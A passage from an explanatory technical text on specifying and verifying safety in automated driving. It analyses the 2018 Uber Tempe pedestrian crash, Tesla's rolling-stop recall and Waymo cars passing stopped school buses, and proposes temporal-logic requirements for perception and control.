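In a driving simulator, the test car had to follow another car and stay in its lane. The system used YOLO to find the other car, LaneNet to find the lane, and a depth camera to measure distances. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather, and in the other 45 it hit the car in front or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and added an average of 2.8% to the driving time.

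In the other 12, the method's set of possible states sometimes left out the true state. These sets came from a third neural network, used alongside YOLO and LaneNet and trained on about 5,000 examples. In tests, the sets contained the true state only 91.2% of the time, but the theorem behind the method assumes that they always do. The choice of controller also seems to matter, because nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering method and none with another.

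A limit on the error in metres doesn't help if the network fails to detect the other car. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car in front disappeared from the perception system for more than 0.4 s during highway driving. Our car would travel only 12 m in that time, but the paper's controller treated the other car as a new object when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

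*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes measuring a missed detection by how hard the car has to brake afterwards. If our car travels at 30 m/s towards a stationary car and detects it at 90 m, it has to brake at 5 m/s². If our car doesn't detect the stationary car until 60 m, it has to brake at 7.5 m/s², which is harder than the proof assumes it can brake.

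When a detection is missing, the controller has no information about the gap. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) shows that cruise control can't correct its following error until detection returns. The guarantee is therefore only statistical and depends on how often detections fail and how quickly they return.

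## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet (107 m) away, which left enough time to stop.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't assign legal blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The vehicle was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. The system did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped, while an operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The SUV was in the right-hand lane, and the speed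 limit was 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the SUV's left to its right, at a place with street lights but no crosswalk.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
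| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the SUV's lane |
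| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; braking suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; suppression ends and a warning sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The SUV was slowing slightly before the crash, but only because its route turned right at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around Herzberg on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency for the first time.

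### How a new label erased her movement

The software predicted where an object would go from its goal and its tracking history. The goal depended on the label and the location, so a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would normally have the goal of travelling along that lane. The tracking history was the list of places where the sensors had already found the object. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what happened when the label changed:

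1. The software stopped using the object's history.
2. With only one position left, it couldn't calculate a velocity, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was.
3. If the label then lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted that the object would travel along its lane.
4. If the new label was "other", the object had no goal, and the software ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path.

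So the software kept switching between a stationary object and one moving parallel to the SUV, and never predicted that Herzberg would cross.

Her movement was steady enough to predict. She was about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before the impact, and at 3.9 seconds she had just entered the lane next to the SUV's, about 20 feet from the median. At that speed, just under 6 feet per second, she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in about 2.3 seconds and reach the SUV's lane about 1.6 seconds before the impact. The sensors detected her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds. The investigators reconstructed her positions afterwards, but even a rough estimate of her velocity at the time would have shown that she was crossing the road.

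The software also didn't assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who weren't near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from Herzberg's velocity that she would cross, but only if it had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian. Uber had reason to expect people to cross there. Its vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators trained for encounters with people crossing outside crosswalks, and told investigators that these were routine.

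### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator when this second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

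If the danger remained after one second, the system braked up to its limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded a warning and started to slow gradually. It would not brake as hard as it could just to make an impact less severe.

At 1.2 seconds, the SUV was about 22 m from the point of impact, as calculated from the recorded speeds. Within Uber's limits, it needed about 40 m to stop, partly because the brakes would take 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². The collision was therefore already unavoidable by braking within those limits when the suppression began. (The police found that the SUV could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. At that rate it could have stopped in about 21 m, but only if the brakes had reached full force instantly.)

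The suppression still mattered, because braking could have reduced the impact speed. Braking at a constant 7 m/s² over those 22 m would have lowered that speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. With Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, it would have been between 30 and 35 mph.

### Requirements on labels

Local robustness would not have addressed this error, because that property concerns small changes to one input, and Herzberg's label changed between sensor readings taken at different times.

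Another option is to require that labels stay the same over time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) does this in a logic for statements about space and time. One of its example requirements is that once an object has a class, it must keep it. In the recorded example data, one object's class changes from cyclist to pedestrian, which breaks the requirement.

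Uber could have used such a check to find unstable labels in its recordings. But a system that meets the requirement also can't correct a wrong label. If Herzberg had remained a "vehicle" throughout, the software would probably have kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane.

### Keeping the history, whatever the label

A more useful requirement allows the label to change but protects the history. Write pₜ(o) for the measured position of object o at time t, and Hₜ(o) for its list of stored positions:

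always: if the system detects the same object o at times t − 1 and t, then Hₜ(o) is Hₜ₋₁(o) with pₜ(o) added, whatever labels o had at the two times

This is a safety property, because deleting a single history violates it permanently. Uber's software was designed in a way that violated it. The requirement applies to the ordinary software around the network, so engineers can check it without analysing the network.

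Keeping the history would probably not have been enough, however. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had a short history for Herzberg and still predicted that she would follow the lane. A second condition is needed:

always: the predicted paths of o include the one on which it continues at the velocity calculated from Hₜ(o)

The software may still predict that a bicycle will follow its lane, but it must also consider that the bicycle may keep moving sideways.

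### Braking for any object in the path

The other requirement concerns the SUV's behaviour:

always: if any object, whatever its label, is in the SUV's path or will be there when the SUV arrives, and its distance is at most D, then the SUV brakes at b or harder

Here D is the stopping distance from the earlier sections, calculated for braking at b.

Without the words "or will be there", the requirement would have applied only from 1.5 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was first partly in the SUV's lane and about 28 m away. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the SUV would still have hit her at about 25 mph. To predict where she would be, the software needed her velocity, and therefore her earlier positions.

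If the system had kept the history, gentle braking could have been enough to avoid the crash. The SUV was 243 feet (74 m) away 3.9 seconds before impact. If it had begun to brake at 3 m/s² half a second later, it would have reached the point of impact about two seconds later than it did, at about 9 mph. By then Herzberg would have walked more than 10 feet farther and left the SUV's lane.

*Perception Simplex* (2022) also separates collision avoidance from labels. According to the paper, a vehicle can avoid an obstacle if it knows only the obstacle's distance, within a known error, and the line on the road past which the obstacle makes it unsafe to drive. It needs the obstacle's class only for other parts of driving. If the obstacle is a person crossing the road, the line must also allow for where they will be when the vehicle arrives.

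### What these requirements cost in false braking

Mistakes about which detections belong together can make a vehicle brake, though keeping the history doesn't do so by itself. Suppose the sensors detect a parked car and, a tenth of a second later, a post one metre to its side. If the software treats them as one object, that object seems to be moving sideways at 10 m/s, perhaps into the vehicle's path. Starting a new history avoids this error, but a change of label is a poor reason to start one when the position has hardly changed.

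Braking for every object would cause more unnecessary braking. The vehicle would brake for drifting plastic bags, clouds of steam and false reflections, and for many pedestrians who walk towards the road and then stop at the kerb. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 44 mph must begin to respond about 1.9 seconds before it would reach a person's path. Somebody walking as fast as Herzberg covers about 11 feet in that time, so the vehicle would have to respond to people that far from its lane. For a vehicle travelling at 25 mph, the distance is about 7 feet.

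False braking can also cause collisions. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's vehicles were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit them from behind. NTSB doesn't say how many followed unnecessary braking, but the figure makes Uber's concern easier to understand.

After the crash, Uber removed the one-second suppression and reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. It was testing at no more than 25 mph at that point, so we can't infer from this how often a vehicle would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph.

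### The labels, the design and the people

The perception system failed to recognise the pedestrian as a pedestrian at any point in 5.6 seconds. The NTSB doesn't say which parts of the system were neural networks, so the networks were responsible for the wrong labels at most. Engineers chose the rest of the software's behaviour, including the discarded histories, the missing goal for pedestrians and the suppressed braking.

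Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving. Both companies thought the two radars would interfere, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In a simulation by Volvo, its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. The SUV often didn't have to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

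The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

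Her distraction was also a predictable weakness of the design, which relied on her when the software would not brake. People are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and she had completed this route 73 times. Uber had cut the number of operators per vehicle from two to one about five months earlier. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

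### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. It also braked to reduce the severity of crashes it couldn't prevent. Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 to 20 m/s³. For a car traveling at 43 mph and braking at up to 7 m/s², this shortens the stopping distance from about 40 m to 30 m.

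Uber now left Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking on, after changing its own radar frequency and working with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands would take priority. It put a second operator back in each vehicle and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also set up a separate safety department.

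Uber replayed the crash's sensor data through its September 2018 software. The company reported that this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash. Because this version also labelled her correctly, the simulation doesn't show whether the new rule about histories would have saved her if the labels had kept changing.

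## Cars that slowed or stopped and then went on: Tesla's rolling stops and Waymo at school buses

In the Tempe crash, the software never recognised the pedestrian as a pedestrian. Cars have also broken stop rules in cases that a misread sign doesn't fully explain. Tesla deliberately programmed cars to roll through some stop signs, and Waymo driverless taxis slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past them while children were getting on or off.

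### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla released a feature called "rolling stop" to customers who were testing Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. The feature worked at all-way stops, where every road into the intersection has a stop sign. It let the car drive through at up to 5.6 mph without first coming to a complete stop. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the company gave seven conditions that all had to hold:

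- The feature is switched on in the car's settings.
- The intersection is an all-way stop.
- The car is travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The car detects no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- The car detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
- Visibility is sufficient as the car approaches.
- Every road into the intersection has a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise the car came to a complete stop. Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature, then recalled all 53,822 cars that had it and switched it off with a software update. The company knew of no related crashes or injuries.

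For the invented car at the stop sign, the bad state that most closely matched traffic law was crossing the line without having stopped. Tesla's software allowed this, which was illegal in most US states, according to Green Car Reports' *Tesla vehicles recalled for rolling past stop signs*. The software's conditions about cars, pedestrians and cyclists correspond to a different bad state, being in the intersection at the same time as someone else.

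The exception has some logic, because a car travelling at 5.6 mph stops in about 2.3 m, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 3 m/s². But the conditions depend on what the car detects, and it may not detect a cyclist behind a parked van. A complete stop gives the sensors and the driver more time to notice one. Tesla wrote that entering the intersection without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

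The mistake behind these violations was in the specification, so more accurate networks wouldn't have prevented them. The car rolled through when the networks correctly identified an all-way stop and detected that nobody was near, but if they detected a pedestrian who wasn't there, it stopped, as the law requires. Even if engineers had proved that the software always followed the seven conditions, the car would still have broken the law.

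### Waymo and the stop arm

A US school bus has flashing red lights and one or more stop arms, which are hinged stop signs that swing out from its side while children get on or off. All 50 states require vehicles to stop for these signals, according to NHTSA figures in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

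Waymo told reporters that the car had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. That would make the Atlanta incident a perception problem. But when Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December, it described a different fault.

### A rule about getting out of the way

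Waymo's software includes a rule against blocking priority vehicles such as buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to make room.

By this account, the car had recognised the bus and was yielding to it, but then went on because its prediction was wrong and the rule about making room overrode the rule about waiting. This could have happened even if the networks that detect buses had met every requirement on their labels. Waymo's fix reversed the priority of the two rules, so a car no longer moves out of the way when it should be waiting for a school bus.

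This fault doesn't account for every violation. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it, all from 25 September to 14 November. By 20 November, the Austin school district in Texas had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine from May 2025 to late January. Waymo wrote that its engineers found the fault while looking into "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some cars had done so before the August release.

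### Violations after the fix

Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, the district's lawyers complained in a letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), that five violations had occurred since Waymo's assurance of 5 November. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Because Waymo updated its cars in stages, some of the cars involved may not yet have had the fix.

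This can't explain the later violations. A district official said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* that on 1 December, a car passed a bus that had been stopped with its signals on for nearly a minute. Three more violations followed in December and one on 12 January, bringing the total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

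The district's count works out to about 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November and about 0.7 a week from then to 12 January, although schools were closed for part of the second period. This is consistent with Waymo's claim of "material improvement", but the fix didn't make the cars obey the rule every time.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. The district's police have issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles passing its buses, and Waymo's 24 are a very small share. The police answered that about 98% of those who received a violation in the first semester didn't receive a second. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter, because Waymo's fleet meets thousands of school buses a week across the country and a single driver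 meets far fewer. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus, but the public filings don't include the answer.

Waymo and the district also had different kinds of requirement in mind. Waymo's claim is about a rate, like the accident rates that ISO 21448 allows, while the district wanted a safety property. It demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would comply with the law. This would have kept the cars from passing school buses during those hours, but it would also have stopped the taxi service for more than eight hours a day. Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when there is proof that its software breaks road rules. He notes that Waymo could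 also have put safety drivers in the cars.

### Stay stopped until the arm is withdrawn

Texas law requires drivers to stop for the bus and to remain stopped. To write the second part as a property over time, let s mean that the car is stationary, and e that a school bus for which it must stop has its arm extended. The property is

always: if s and e, then s W (not e)

The symbol W stands for "weak until" and means "unless and until". The formula requires a car that has stopped for an extended arm to stay stopped unless and until the bus withdraws the arm.

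This rule is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's test, because nothing that happens later can undo a violation. Suppose a computer records the state ten times a second. A run breaks the rule exactly when the arm is extended at two consecutive moments and the car is stationary at the first but moving at the second. The run still breaks the rule if the car brakes again after a metre.

The ordinary "until" of temporal logic would also require the bus to withdraw its arm eventually. The car can't control this liveness property, and a car waiting forever at a jammed arm would violate the specification. Under the weak "until", the waiting car complies, though engineers would need a separate plan for getting it moving again.

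A correct label in one frame isn't enough to satisfy the property. If the arm stays out for a minute, a camera taking ten images a second produces 600 images. If the network labels 99.9% of them correctly and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 45%, so software that drove off after a single wrong label would break the rule at almost half of the buses. Storing the label helps, as it does for stop signs, but the software should delete it only when it sees that the arm is back against the bus. It shouldn't delete the label just because it can no longer see the arm, since a passing lorry may be hiding it.

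Even 600 correct labels aren't enough if another rule can still send the car forward, which is what Waymo described in its recall.

The property also has a gap, because a car that never stops can't break a rule about staying stopped. In the first event that Waymo linked to the fault, the car slowed to 5 mph and then went on. On 19 December, another car seemed to slow without stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. A second requirement covers these cases:

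always: if the arm was already extended when the car was at distance D from the bus, the car doesn't reach the bus while the arm is still extended

Here D is the stopping distance, about 49 m at 35 mph with a half-second delay and braking at 3 m/s². This requirement isn't enough on its own either. Children often cross in front of the bus, so an oncoming car that sets off too early can hit them before it reaches the bus.

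### The event of 12 January 2026

The NTSB opened an investigation of the Austin incidents on 23 January. It published early findings on one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended on the driver's side. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way in the left eastbound lane. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from video:

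| Event | Stop arms | Waymo car | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Waymo car is the first vehicle to stop for the bus | Extended | Stationary | Kept |
| Three vehicles pass the bus in the other westbound lane | Extended | Stationary | Kept |
| The Waymo car sends a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" | Extended | Stationary | Kept |
| A fourth vehicle passes, in the right eastbound lane | Extended | Stationary | Kept |
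| The remote worker, in Novi, Michigan, replies "No" | Extended | Stationary | Kept |
| The Waymo car drives past the bus | Extended | Moving | Broken |
| The vehicle behind the Waymo car passes too | Extended | Already past | Broken |

Nobody was hurt, and there was no crash. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles. Their drivers' behaviour makes Waymo's comparison with humans easier to understand, but the rule for the Waymo car depends only on the bus's stop arm.

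Until it received the reply, the Waymo car had behaved better than any of the drivers who passed it. A test that checked only whether the car recognised the bus in time to stop would have counted this encounter as a success.

### The remote worker belongs to the system

As the NTSB uses the term, remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. The person doesn't steer. The car's software sends the question, receives the answer and acts on it, so how it responds to a "No" is a design decision, like how hard it brakes.

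NHTSA's investigation also covers remote assistance. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions sent to Waymo about six weeks before the January event, defines the system under investigation to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the automated driving. NHTSA first asks what role remote assistance plays, and what criteria the software or the remote worker uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus.

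The same can be done in a proof. In Daggitt and colleagues' argument from the network-level property ψ to the system-level property Φ, a remote worker adds another input, the answer h, and perhaps another assumption, χ:

for every f and h: ψ(f) and χ(h) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f, h)))

As before, f is any network and S is the ordinary software. Here W is the model of the physical world. If the software always acts on the worker's answer, χ must include the assumption that the worker never replies "No" while the signals are active. This assumption was false on 12 January, so the proof would not have guaranteed anything about that car.

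No verification tool can prove χ, because it is a claim about people. A company can only measure how often its workers get the answer wrong. If they were wrong once in 1,000 questions, and the fleet sent 100 such questions a day while buses had their arms out, a car would wrongly drive on about once every ten days. (These numbers are invented.)

The alternative is to design the software so that Φ holds whatever the worker replies. For example, a "No" might count only if the car's own cameras also show that the arm is withdrawn. A wrong answer could then break the rule only if the network made the same mistake. But a car probably sends a question because its own software has low confidence, so it would often have to wait longer, with traffic building up behind it. Asking a second worker would be quicker and would help if the first had pressed the wrong button, but much less if both were looking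 at the same unclear picture.

The question has two parts, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" doesn't show which part the worker rejected. Even a correct "No" is out of date if the driver extends the arm a second later, so the software has to keep checking for the arm after the reply.

A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless car companies use remote workers, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade publication.

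### The recall query and the unknown causes

The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause for the January event. Its early findings don't explain why the software sent the question, what the remote worker could see, or why the answer was "No". Passing vehicles may have blocked the view of the stop arms, the picture may have been poor, or the worker may have made a mistake. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

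We also don't know what the car's networks output about the arms, either when the car stopped or when it drove off, so we can't tell whether a better network would have made the question unnecessary. The fault that Waymo described in December may have played no part. If so, the fix could have worked as intended and the car would still have passed the bus.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that the NTSB is also investigating a later violation, in which a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March.

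In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents after it. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A recall query can lead to another recall, but it isn't a finding that the fix failed.

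The word "most" is hard to interpret without the totals, which NHTSA has marked as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Most of the incidents could therefore have come after the fix even if cars were passing buses much less often by then. But the incidents after the fix do show that it didn't remove every cause.

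Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. It also said in its recall report that the fault had caused no collisions. If the statement about citations is complete, it is the best sign so far that the later changes worked, although the period includes the summer holidays. A car can also pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first event that Waymo linked to the fault. The company hasn't publicly explained what it changed after the recall, so outsiders can't tell whether it improved the networks, the rules for when a car drives on, or how remote workers respond. The NTSB's full report could provide some of this information, but School Bus Fleet estimated that it would come one to two years after the investigation began, in 2027 or early 2028.
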